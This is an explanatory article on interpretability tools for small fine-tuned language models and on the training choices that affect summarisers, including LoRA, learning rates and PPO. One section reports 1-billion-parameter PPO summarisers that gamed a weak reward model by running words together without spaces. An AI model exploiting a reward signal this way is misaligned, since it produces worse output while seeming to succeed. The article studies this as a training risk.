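# What Inspection of Fine-Tuned Small Language Models Reveals About the Abstractions They Learn

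## Small language models, fine-tuning and ways of looking inside

A language model is a neural network that gives a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers first train it on a very large, general collection of documents (pretraining) and often train it further on something narrower, such as news articles paired with summaries (fine-tuning). The model before fine-tuning is called the base model. Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a great deal, and it does so entirely by changing numbers that anyone with a copy of the model can print out, but reading those numbers explains very little. A model that writes respectable summaries might have learned something like an internal notion of what an article is mainly about, or it might have learned little more than the length, tone and opening phrases of news summaries.

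Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to tell such cases apart by studying a network's internal computations as well as its outputs. Much of this work uses small language models, which here means pretrained text models with roughly 70 million to 3 billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training sets). These models have the same basic parts as much larger ones.

### The parts of a transformer

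Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in a table. The length of that vector, called the model's width, stays the same from the first layer to the last. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of models built for scientific study. The smallest has 70 million parameters, 6 layers and a width of 512. The 160-million-parameter model has 12 layers and a width of 768, and the largest has 12 billion parameters, 36 layers and a width of 5,120. Only about 19 million of the smallest model's parameters are in its layers. The rest make up the tables that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens.

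Each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. A layer does not replace this vector; it computes something from it and adds the result. Writing h for the vector, a standard layer does this:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

Because every step is an addition, the vector at any layer equals the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats this as central to the field because it lets researchers split the computation into separate contributions, then delete or swap one and see what happens. Models also rescale the vector before each component uses it, which complicates the split, and the survey handles the rescaling by approximation.

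Attention heads move information from earlier positions to later ones. The 160-million-parameter Pythia model has 12 of them in each layer. At every position, a head computes three short vectors called a query, a key and a value. It scores how well the query at the current position matches the key at that position and at each earlier one, and turns the scores into weights that add up to one. It then multiplies the weighted sum of the values by another matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. One well-studied type, the induction head, copies tokens from earlier in the text. If a text contains the tokens A B C and later A B again, an induction head at the second B puts most of its weight on the earlier C and raises the probability that C comes next.

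The MLP (multilayer perceptron) handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix to get a longer list of numbers, commonly four times as long, passes each number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original width. The entries of the longer list are the model's neurons. Barez and colleagues roughly distinguish attention, which routes and combines information across positions, from MLPs, which often transform it and retrieve facts. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score per token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

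### How a pretrained model is adapted

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs pairs of an input x and a wanted output y, say an article and its reference summary. The loss for one pair is a sum over the tokens of y:

Loss = Σₜ −log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Each term measures how much probability the model gave to the next reference token, given the article and the reference tokens before it. Suppose a summary has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22, or about 2.30. If training raises the probabilities to 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the loss falls to about 1.02. Training repeatedly calculates how the loss depends on each weight and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the same objective as a sum to maximise and list summarisation among its uses.

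The loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to the reference wording, and has no term for main points or accuracy. A model can lower the loss somewhat just by learning a newspaper's house style, so a falling loss does not by itself show that the model has formed an abstraction.

Preference training pushes the model towards outputs that people or a reward function rate higher. Three methods recur in work on small models:

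- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) lets the model write outputs, scores them, usually with a second network that has learned to imitate human ratings, and shifts the weights towards higher-scoring outputs in deliberately limited steps.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the scoring network and trains on pairs of outputs, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one while holding the model near its starting point.
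- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several outputs for the same prompt, scores each, and makes those above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

Any of these objectives can update all the weights, or only a small add-on. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is the usual add-on. It freezes an original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

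W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The rank r is the number of independent directions the update can use, and α is a constant that scales the update. Hu and colleagues initialize A with random values and B with zeros, so the adapted model starts out identical to the base model.

Full fine-tuning of a 768 by 768 matrix trains 589,824 weights. LoRA at rank r trains r × (768 + 768), following the general count in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023). That is 1,536 weights at rank 1, about 0.25% of the full matrix, and 12,288 at rank 8, about 2%. At rank 1, A is a single row and B a single column, so the adapter computes how far its input points along one direction and adds a second fixed direction to the output, scaled by that amount.

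It is not obvious that such a narrow change is enough for useful adaptation. Hu and colleagues hypothesised that the weight changes needed for adaptation are themselves low-rank. They trained 0.3 million weights on top of RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter text model, and averaged 87.2 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Full fine-tuning averaged 86.4, a figure they took from earlier work. GLUE does not test text generation, however, so these results do not show which learning rate and rank suit summarisation.

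### What would count as an abstraction

In a model, an abstraction is an internal quantity that takes similar values for many different inputs, drops their details, and helps produce the output. An abstractive summary is a summary in new wording, whereas an extractive summary copies sentences from the source. A model could write an abstractive summary without using an abstraction, for example by turning "the central bank raised its key rate" into "borrowing costs went up" through a learned swap of phrases, with no general notion of rising rates. It could also use an abstraction to write an extractive summary, copying a sentence word for word because some internal quantity marks it as the main point.

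The idea that a few numbers can replace many has several sources. One is the natural abstraction hypothesis, from AI alignment research. One can predict the pressure of a gas in a box from its energy, volume and number of molecules, without knowing where each molecule is. According to the hypothesis, many everyday concepts are low-dimensional summaries of this sort, sufficient for predicting things far away, and quite different learning systems will arrive at roughly the same ones. The claim about convergence is contested, since people in different cultures and professions divide the same material into different concepts. The more modest claim, that low-dimensional summaries often suffice for distant predictions, is the useful one for language models. When a model summarises an article, the distant thing to predict is a sentence it will write hundreds of tokens after the article's opening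 paragraph.

Every case of fine-tuning below faces the same three questions.

**Can the quantity be read off the activations?** An activation is a vector that the model computes for a particular input, such as the residual stream at one layer and position. If no procedure recovers the quantity from activations, a claim that the model represents it is unsupported. This test is fairly easy to pass, because a vector of several hundred numbers holds a lot of incidental information.

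An abstraction should be compressed, meaning that the same direction, or the same few directions, should track the quantity across many texts that differ in subject and wording. If a model had memorised a private tag for every training article, a researcher with the right lookup table could read off each article's main point perfectly, even though the model contained no abstraction. Testing the model on unseen articles would reveal this. A low-dimensional representation need not be a single straight line. Barez and colleagues judge the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that concepts correspond to single directions, to be a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

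Barez and colleagues divide the question of whether changing a quantity changes the output into three criteria, which they wrote for features from sparse autoencoders but which apply widely. Removing the quantity should remove the behaviour (necessity), activating it alone should produce the behaviour (sufficiency), and the effect should match the concept without affecting others (specificity). A quantity can do well on one criterion and badly on another. For example, if the model stores the same information twice, deleting one copy may have no effect, so a quantity that matters can fail the necessity test.

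### The tools, from weaker evidence to stronger

The most direct way to begin is to subtract the base model's weight matrices from the fine-tuned model's and see where the differences are large, or whether they point in a few directions. With LoRA, the matrix product BA is already this difference. But the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. A large change may act only on directions that ordinary text never activates, and the effect of a small change early in the network may grow as later layers process it.

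Researchers can also run the same text through the base and fine-tuned models and subtract the activations. This is one form of model diffing, the study of how fine-tuning changes a model's internals. Unlike a difference in weights, the result depends on the input text. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (K, 2026) applies this method to Gemma-2-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, and notes that the change in activations can spread over many more directions than the rank of the adapter. The method shows which activations changed, but some of those changes may have no effect.

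A probe is a simple classifier, often logistic regression, trained to predict a property from a model's activations, such as the tense of a sentence or whether a passage is about sport. High accuracy on new examples shows that the property can be read from the activations, but not that the model uses it. Suppose a tiny model sorts news items into sport and finance, and just before its output it holds two numbers for each item. The first, s, is +1 for sport and −1 for finance. The second, t, is +1 if the main verb is in the past tense and −1 if it is in the present. The output score for "sport" is 3 × s + 0 × t, so a probe could read the tense from t even though it has no effect on the score.

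| News item | s | t | Probe's reading of tense | Model's score for "sport" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport, past tense | +1 | +1 | past | +3 |
| Sport, present tense | +1 | −1 | present | +3 |
| Finance, past tense | −1 | +1 | past | −3 |
| Finance, present tense | −1 | −1 | present | −3 |

A probe on t reads the tense correctly every time, but flipping t in any row leaves the score unchanged, while flipping s reverses it. Tense is in the activations, perhaps left over from pretraining, but the model doesn't use it for this task. A probe could also predict tense from s alone, even in a model that had discarded tense, if every sport item in the probe's data happened to be in the past tense and every finance item in the present.

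Real networks behave like the toy in this respect. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from the models' sentence vectors with 78% to 83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, and did about equally well on models trained on mixed tenses. In a separate comparison, accuracy for tense fell to between 60% and 63% when models started from random word vectors instead of pretrained ones, so much of what the probes found had come from pretraining. These were older architectures, not transformers, but researchers probing any fine-tuned model need to probe its base model too, or they will mistake inherited information for something the fine-tuning taught. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, lists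 the disconnect between the probe and the original model as one of the method's main limitations, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) likewise describes probes as tools for finding correlations.

A probe also finds only what the researcher thought to ask about. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) start without a list of properties. They respond to an awkward fact about neurons, which is that a single one often reacts to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation, still a hypothesis, is that models pack more features into a vector than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. An SAE rewrites an activation h as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. An encoder turns h into a long list z of feature strengths, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ from z. The training loss has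 two parts:

Loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second adds up the feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers then guess a feature's meaning from the texts on which it is strongest.

SAE features need careful interpretation. Barez and colleagues report that 10% to 50% of the features in a poorly tuned SAE may never fire. A general feature can also fail to fire when a narrower one fires instead, as when a "starts with S" feature misses the word "short" because there is a separate feature for "short". Two SAEs that differ only in random seed often share fewer than half their features. This last problem is serious for work on fine-tuning. If a researcher trains one SAE on the base model and another on the fine-tuned model, a feature that appears only in the second may result from the seed rather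 than from fine-tuning. SAEs provide evidence about readability and compression, but researchers must intervene on the model to learn whether a feature affects its output.

Steering is the simplest intervention. The researcher picks a direction v, adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes, and checks whether the text changes as predicted. If adding a supposed "finance" direction makes summaries of football matches mention transfer fees, the direction has an effect. But adding a large enough vector in almost any direction will disturb a model's writing, so the result means little without a comparison against random vectors of the same length. Steering also shows only what the direction can do when it is added artificially, which may differ from what it does on ordinary inputs.

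Ablation removes part of a model's computation, for example by zeroing a head's output, replacing it with its average, or removing a single direction from the residual stream. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) combines ablation with probing by erasing a property from the model's representation and measuring how much the main task suffers. Removing any information tends to hurt performance, so the method needs controls. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) therefore tests whether the drop is larger than the drop from removing an equal amount of random information, and whether putting the property back restores performance. A null result is harder to interpret, since other components sometimes compensate for the missing one.

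Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the corresponding activation from another. For example, researchers might run a model on two articles that differ only in whether interest rates rise or fall, copying the activation at one layer and position from the "rise" run into the "fall" run. If the summary of the second article switches from "fell" to "rose", that location carried the information and later layers used it. Because the inserted values come from a real input, they are more likely to occur in practice than those produced by adding a steering vector of arbitrary length. Patching also works between a base model and its fine-tuned version, because the two have the same shape. Researchers repeat the operation over many components to look for a circuit, a subset of components and connections that accounts for the behaviour.

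Even a careful set of patches has limits. Barez and colleagues point out that most circuit-finding methods explain the choice of one specific token, and that behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to analyse. Writing a summary is one such behaviour. They add that identifying a mechanism does not automatically give reliable control over it.

### Why researchers study small models

The most obvious reason to study small models is that inspecting them takes less computation. Inspection tools can be larger than the model they inspect. A cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that spans every layer, needs a number of weights that grows with the square of the model's width and roughly with the square of its depth. With 32 features per dimension, the formula from Barez and colleagues gives about 1.7 billion weights for a 12-layer model of width 768, and about 388 billion for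 Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers and a width of 3,584. The survey estimates that training one such suite for Gemma-2-9B takes roughly 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end graphics processor.

Researchers also study small models because their weights are easier to get. Companies that sell the most capable models mostly keep the weights private, and all the tools above except reading the output require them. Some small models also come with checkpoints, which are copies saved at different points in training. Biderman and colleagues trained every Pythia model on the same documents in the same order and published 154 checkpoints for each, so anyone can follow an internal change from the start of training.

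Small models also make it practical to repeat training with different random seeds. The seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the make-up of each batch, so a result from one seed may be an accident. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compares ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was mostly stable, with two outliers among the fifty runs, but individual answers varied much more. Agreement between runs on multiple-choice questions settled at a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two models with the same recipe and similar scores can therefore disagree on many questions, so a mechanism found in a single run is weaker evidence about the recipe than it looks.

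It is uncertain how far the findings apply to larger models. Van der Wal and colleagues tracked probes for seven linguistic properties, including sentiment and part of speech, during training and saw similar trajectories at every model size. They take this as a sign that trends in smaller models predict those in larger ones, but their largest model had 410 million parameters. Biderman and colleagues found an effect that a study of models this small would have missed. After 65,000 training steps, just under halfway through training, models with 2.8 billion parameters or more began to do better on questions whose terms had occurred more often in the pretraining data. Smaller models largely lacked this pattern.

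Toy models are even less like large ones. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that they may differ in architecture, training objective and data as well as size. Barez and colleagues find fair support for the view that similar attention patterns and circuits recur across models and scales, and weaker support for the view that internal representations match. A researcher who finds a copying circuit in a model of 100 million parameters therefore has some reason to look for the same algorithm in one of 100 billion, but much less reason to expect it in the same heads or along the same directions.

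## Which training choices matter when a small model learns to summarise

Training details that papers tend to leave to an appendix can change a fine-tuned summariser more than the method in the title. A badly chosen learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) can make a good method look poor. It can also leave an adapter that has hardly learned the task, so that inspecting it reveals little.

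### One recipe from start to finish

Three datasets recur in this work. CNN/DailyMail pairs news articles with a few highlight sentences written by the outlets' editors. XSum pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Reddit TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") pairs forum posts with the short versions their posters added.

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) documented a complete recipe for the Reddit data in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, aiming to reproduce a 2020 OpenAI project on preference training. They used Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, the last of which is larger than most models discussed here. Their first stage is ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

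The training set has 116,722 posts with reference summaries. An earlier filter removed long references, so none exceeds 53 tokens in Pythia's vocabulary. Each prompt gives the subreddit, the title and the post, and ends with "TL;DR:". The space after the colon goes at the start of the summary because tokenisers of this kind usually attach a space to the word that follows it. Ending the prompt with a space would give the model a sequence it has rarely seen.

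Prompts may not exceed 512 tokens. When a post is too long, the code deletes its last paragraph rather than cutting mid-sentence, which shortens one example prompt from 519 tokens to 449. The code then appends an end-of-text token to every reference summary and fills the rest of the row with a separate padding token, so that all rows in a batch have the same length. Many developers use one token for both purposes. Huang and colleagues advise against this because training code normally skips padding when it computes the loss, so it would also skip the end-of-text token and the model would never learn to stop.

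Training minimises the sum of negative log-probabilities from the previous section. The optimiser is AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ that declines along a cosine curve. Training stops after one pass over the data, which takes about 912 updates with batches of 128. Other recipes, for instance, allow up to ten passes but stop after three without improvement on held-out data.

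Huang and colleagues computed ROUGE against the reference summaries on the validation set, and larger models scored higher. They also asked GPT-3.5 to choose between the model's summary and the human reference, presented in random order, on accuracy, coverage and coherence. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-3.5 chose its summary.

### What ROUGE measures

ROUGE counts overlap between a generated summary and a reference. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Each count yields a precision P (matches divided by the length of the generated summary) and a recall R (matches divided by the length of the reference), and papers usually report the combination:

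F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the reference is "the central bank raised its key rate", which has seven words and six adjacent pairs.

| Generated summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| the central bank cut its key rate | 85.7 | 66.7 | 85.7 |
| borrowing costs went up | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| rate key its raised bank central the | 100 | 0 | 14.3 |

The false summary scores far above the reasonable paraphrase, and a scrambled version of the reference gets full marks on ROUGE-1. These are extreme cases, and averages over thousands of summaries do give some indication of whether a model picks out the right content. But ROUGE doesn't measure whether a summary is true, and it penalises the rewording that makes a summary abstractive. A sentence copied from the article can score well if the reference uses similar words.

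BERTScore, a common supplement, compares the two texts using a language model's internal vectors, so it gives some credit for synonyms, but it still measures similarity to one reference. Neither score is direct evidence of an abstraction inside the model, and differences in length and phrasing alone can shift either score by two or three points.

### LoRA against full fine-tuning on medical articles

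Shernazarov, Svitsov and Shi (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Medical Text Summarization*, compared three ways to adapt Flan-T5, a family of instruction-tuned models in which one network reads the input and another writes the output. The data were 119,924 PubMed articles with their abstracts. Full fine-tuning updated every weight. LoRA trained rank-16 adapters on the query and value matrices. Prompt tuning left the whole model frozen and trained only 20 vectors that the code places in front of the input, like a prompt made of numbers instead of words. The three researchers ran each combination of model and method with three random seeds, and these are the mean ROUGE-1 scores:

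| Model | Prompt tuning | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Small (77 million parameters) | 35.56 | 39.04 | 34.47 |
| Flan-T5-Base (248 million) | 36.39 | 41.91 | 38.65 |
| Flan-T5-Large (783 million) | 37.24 | 43.52 | 40.67 |

On the largest model, LoRA trained 4.7 million parameters, compared with 783 million for full fine-tuning, and scored 2.85 points higher. It took 25.4 hours instead of 70.9 and used a quarter of the memory. The standard deviation between seeds was about 0.2 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to the choice of seed. LoRA also scored higher on ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L and BERTScore at every model size.

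It is unclear whether LoRA is the better method, because Shernazarov and colleagues chose the learning rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning differently. For LoRA, they tried several values in a grid search and kept the best, 3 × 10⁻⁴. For full fine-tuning, they used 5 × 10⁻⁵ and gave "standard" as the reason. Repeating a run with three seeds shows how much the result varies at that learning rate, but not how a different rate would have performed.

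LoRA's advantage over full fine-tuning is also suspect because any model that LoRA can produce is one possible setting of the full weights. Full fine-tuning therefore cannot be worse in principle, though training can end at worse weights. Shernazarov and colleagues suggest that the low-rank constraint stops the model from memorising quirks of the training data, and that freezing the original weights protects what the model learned in pretraining. Both explanations are plausible, but memorisation ought to be a bigger problem for the largest model, which has ten times as many weights as the smallest, and the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning is widest on the smallest. On that model, even prompt tuning beat full fine-tuning on ROUGE-1, though not on ROUGE-2. A poorly matched learning rate could produce the same pattern, and a sweep of learning rates for full fine-tuning would settle the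 question.

The input limit affects how to interpret every number in the table. The articles average about 3,100 words, but the models received only the first 512 tokens, at most about a sixth of a typical article. Scientific papers tend to report their results late, so a model often had to summarise findings that were not in its input. The output was also limited to 150 tokens, while the average abstract has about 200 words. A good part of the ROUGE score therefore probably reflects the topic and conventions of medical abstracts, which a model can pick up without condensing an article.

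The rank sweep is more convincing because it compares LoRA only with itself. On Flan-T5-Base, ROUGE-1 rose from 40.82 at rank 4 to 41.34 at rank 8 and 41.91 at rank 16, then levelled off, reaching 42.05 at rank 32 and 42.12 at rank 64. Going from rank 16 to rank 64 quadrupled the number of trained weights but added only 0.21 points, about one standard deviation between seeds. The total gain from rank 4 to rank 64 was 1.3 points, less than the 1.6 that LoRA gained from moving to Flan-T5-Large. Prompt tuning also plateaued, scoring 36.39 with 20 vectors and 35.94 with 80. The plateau in the rank sweep helps researchers who want to inspect the adapter afterwards, since an adapter with fewer directions is easier to read and here scored almost as well.

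### The learning rate and the LoRA variant

Unequal tuning is common in this literature. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) audited 64 studies that proposed improved versions of LoRA, 54 of them from major conferences and journals and the rest influential or recent preprints. Forty-six of the 64 presented results at a fixed learning rate, and only one considered learning rate, batch size and rank together.

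Lee and colleagues then compared nine of the variants with plain LoRA, tuning each method separately. Some variants use more information to set the adapter's starting values, while others change its structure or how the optimiser updates it. In the experiment with the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B (600 million parameters), they fine-tuned on mathematical reasoning at rank 128 and varied the learning rate over three orders of magnitude, with three runs per setting. At their best settings, all ten methods were within 0.84% of one another in accuracy. The best learning rates for plain LoRA and a variant called PiSSA differed by a factor of about ten, so comparing them at any single rate would have favoured one of them.

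Their explanation rests on curvature, meaning how sharply the loss bends around the current weights. Take a single weight θ whose loss is ½λθ², where λ is the curvature. The gradient is λθ, so one step with learning rate η gives

θ_new = θ − ηλθ = (1 − ηλ)θ

If the curvature λ is 1 and the learning rate η is 0.25, each step shrinks the error by a quarter and training converges. If λ is 10, the same learning rate multiplies the error by −1.5 at every step, and training diverges. A learning rate of 0.1 would solve the steep problem (λ = 10) in one step but would need more than twice as many steps as 0.25 on the shallow one (λ = 1). Lee and colleagues measured the largest curvature at the start of training and found it much higher for PiSSA and two other variants that choose the adapter's starting values differently. These methods should therefore need lower learning rates, and in the experiments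 they did.

The result held within 1% to 2% across four tasks, none of them summarisation, and models from 0.6 billion to 13 billion parameters. Some variants did slightly better than LoRA at high rank and slightly worse at low rank, or the reverse. The paper also cites earlier work in which LoRA performed worse than full fine-tuning on difficult programming and mathematics problems, another reason not to generalise from the medical comparison.

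*When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?* (Subedi, Shen and Zhao, 2026) includes a smaller experiment on summarisation, run as a control. The paper studies a variant called PivotLoRA. Instead of random values, it starts the matrix A with the directions along which the frozen model's activations vary most over the training examples. After three passes through the data, it rewrites the adapter in a tidier coordinate system without changing what the adapter computes. PivotLoRA did well on classification with few examples, and the control tested whether it would also help GPT-2 summarise. The paper lists a width of 768, which matches only the smallest of the four GPT-2 sizes, with about 124 million parameters.

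The models were trained on 64 or 256 examples from XSum or CNN/DailyMail, and 500 validation summaries were scored with ROUGE-L, using three seeds. PivotLoRA was tested with two learning-rate recipes. One used a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for both LoRA matrices, A and B. The other, from the classification experiments, gave B an average rate 16 times that of A and divided it unevenly among B's columns. With the single rate, PivotLoRA beat plain LoRA by an average of 0.2 to 0.3 points, depending on which token positions supplied the starting directions. With the classification recipe, it scored 1.5 to 5.1 points below plain LoRA.

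That second range compares two different methods, so isolating the recipe's effect requires comparing PivotLoRA with itself under each recipe. When the starting directions came from an average over the whole sequence, switching from the single rate to the classification recipe lowered ROUGE-L by between about 1.6 points (CNN/DailyMail, 64 examples) and 5.3 points (XSum, 64 examples). In both cases, the recipe had several times the effect of the variant. The control used only one model and very little data, but its result agrees with that of Lee and colleagues.

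It also gives a rough idea of how much more examples help at this scale. With plain LoRA, going from 64 to 256 examples raised ROUGE-L from 21.2 to 22.7 on CNN/DailyMail but barely changed it on XSum, from 18.5 to 18.4. Fine-tuning on a whole dataset uses hundreds of times more data, so the XSum result is not a reason to avoid collecting more examples.

The classification results complicate the claim that tuning makes all variants equal. On three tasks with 64 labelled examples each, Subedi and colleagues compared methods at a shared base learning rate and then at each method's best rate from a sweep. BERT-base, an older text model of about 110 million parameters, averaged 0.522 with plain LoRA and 0.661 with PivotLoRA at the shared rate, and 0.622 and 0.667 after the sweep. Tuning removed about two thirds of PivotLoRA's advantage. Another variant, LoRA+, which speeds up B in the same way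 as the classification recipe, rose from 0.326 to 0.636 and overtook plain LoRA. The choice of variant may matter somewhat when data are very scarce, but a ranking at one learning rate is still a poor guide to which variant is best.

### Preference training on Reddit posts

Reference summaries on Reddit vary in quality, and a model that imitates them closely reproduces their faults. Preference training aims to avoid this, and Huang and colleagues published the first open reproduction of the scaling trends that OpenAI reported in 2020. Preference training has developed considerably since 2024, but few studies of small summarisers describe their procedure in as much detail as theirs.

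After supervised fine-tuning, they trained a reward model. It starts as a copy of the fine-tuned summariser, with a new output layer that returns one number for a post and its summary. The training data are 92,858 pairs of summaries in which a person marked the better one, and the loss for a pair is

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the reward model scores the preferred summary 2 and the other 1, σ(1) is 0.73, so the model gives a 73% probability to the person's actual choice and the loss is 0.31. Equal scores would give a loss of 0.69.

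PPO then trains the summariser to raise this score, minus a penalty for drifting away from the supervised model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × KL

Here KL measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β was 0.05. The summariser wrote a million summaries during training, so it went through the posts between eight and nine times. A summary with no end marker got a fixed score of −1, which pushed the model towards finishing within the length limit. Huang and colleagues used one learning rate throughout and four random seeds for each model size.

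Larger models did better at each stage. On held-out pairs, the reward model agreed with the human choice 62.8% of the time at 1 billion parameters, 66.9% at 2.8 billion and 68.9% at 6.9 billion, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was almost the same on pairs of news summaries, a kind of text the reward models had not trained on. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter summariser to the human reference nearly 80% of the time. Both larger models also beat a 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released.

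Results were worse at 1 billion parameters. Two of the runs drifted very far from the supervised model, with KL values of about 50 and 85. At β = 0.05, these gave penalties of 2.5 and 4.25 points, and both runs still gained enough reward to finish with a higher total. Yet GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the references less than 20% of the time. The summariser had learned to run words together without spaces, which the reward model scored highly. The 1-billion-parameter reward models agreed with GPT-3.5's preferences only about 40% of the time, which is below chance, compared with 72.6% for the 2.8-billion-parameter ones. A weak reward model can therefore raise the training objective while the summaries get worse, and this risk seems greatest for the smallest models.

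Of the many implementation details in the paper, only a few come with a measured effect:

- Reward whitening, which rescales the rewards in each batch to a standard spread, led to shorter summaries and a lower win rate. When Huang and colleagues compared summaries of similar length, the difference disappeared.
- They also trained DPO models on the same pairs in the same order, and computed an implied reward from how far each model had shifted a summary's probability. That implied reward picked the human choice less often than the explicit reward model did, at all three sizes and with all four seeds.
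- Padding a prompt on the left or on the right changed the 6.9-billion-parameter model's rewards by about 0.0005 on average, which is negligible.

The advice about separate end and padding tokens is sound, but it rests on reasoning and experience, not on a comparison.

Summary length also confounds the main result. PPO summaries tended to be longer than supervised ones, and win rates rose with length, either because GPT-3.5 favours longer summaries or because longer ones are better. When Huang and colleagues grouped summaries by length relative to the reference, PPO still beat supervised fine-tuning in every group. That makes the finding fairly solid, although the judge is still a language model.

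For sample summaries, Huang and colleagues checked how the pretrained model ranked each token the fine-tuned model had written, given the same preceding text. Most tokens were the pretrained model's first choice. The fine-tuned models differed mainly at the beginning of the summary and at the end, where they stopped and the pretrained model kept generating text. The paper cautiously concludes that most of the ability to summarise came from pretraining. But because each ranking depends on the preceding text, a few changed words at the start could redirect the whole summary even if the pretrained model ranks every later token highly. The opening tokens are therefore a sensible place to look for whatever fine-tuning added.

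### Preference training below one billion parameters

One might expect models smaller than Huang and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model to do even worse. In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) ran PPO on Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters and SmolLM2 models with 135 and 360 million. They used each model with three text collections, TinyStories (simple children's stories), CNN/DailyMail and Wikipedia text, for a total of 15 configurations.

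Some of the problems Haque and colleagues met were software failures. In one common combination of libraries, the LoRA weights silently became untrainable, so PPO ran to completion and changed nothing. In models below 200 million parameters, low-precision arithmetic made some probability ratios exceed a million within the first few steps. They merged the supervised adapter into the model before attaching a new one, switched to higher precision, and added safeguards that limit extreme rewards and undo broken updates. On the 70-million-parameter model, the unmodified setup learned nothing and a partial fix crashed in the first batch. With all the fixes, training ran to the end, but the reward on TinyStories fell by 0.075.

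Across the 15 configurations, PPO produced three statistically significant gains in reward and one significant loss. The 410-million-parameter Pythia gained 1.355 points on TinyStories and lost 1.043 on the Wikipedia text. SmolLM2-360M gained 0.724 on TinyStories and 0.272 on Wikipedia. None of the five models improved on CNN/DailyMail, where the changes ranged from −0.001 to −0.259.

Haque and colleagues propose that PPO works at this scale when the supervised model is already fluent and the reward signal is informative, and that parameter count matters less. They measure fluency by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. The three-token summary in the previous section, with a total loss of 2.30, has a perplexity of about 2.2, roughly as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens at each step. All the reward gains above 0.2 came from models with a perplexity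 below 20 after supervised training. But three of the five models were also below 20 on CNN/DailyMail, and they gained nothing. An uninformative reward could explain that, but testing this explanation would require a measure of the reward's informativeness that does not depend on the gains it is supposed to predict.

The evidence has other weaknesses. No person judged any of the preference pairs. The code made the worse text of each pair by cutting a passage short, shuffling its sentences or swapping in text from another example, so a reward model could do well by spotting broken text without learning what makes a good summary. The reward gains were measured with the same kind of model that PPO trained against, which makes them weak evidence of quality, as the over-optimised runs at 1 billion parameters show. On the Wikipedia text, SmolLM2-360M's reward rose while its ROUGE-1 fell from 0.206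 to 0.141. The confidence intervals reflect variation among 200 prompts, not among repeated training runs. The paper describes the outputs as continuations of a text, so the CNN/DailyMail result is only indirect evidence about summarisation.

### The choices side by side

The table gives the measured effect of each choice. ROUGE scores cannot be compared across rows because the rows use different data and input limits.

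| Choice | Measured effect | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | With LoRA, ROUGE-1 rose from 39.04 at 77 million parameters to 43.52 at 783 million (Shernazarov and colleagues). Reward-model accuracy rose from 62.8% at 1 billion to 68.9% at 6.9 billion (Huang and colleagues). | Fairly firm. Both studies repeated runs with several seeds, and the direction was the same throughout. |
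| Method | LoRA scored 2.85 to 4.57 ROUGE-1 points above full fine-tuning and used a quarter of the memory on the largest model (Shernazarov and colleagues). | Weak as a ranking, because only LoRA's learning rate came from a reported search. The memory saving is solid. |
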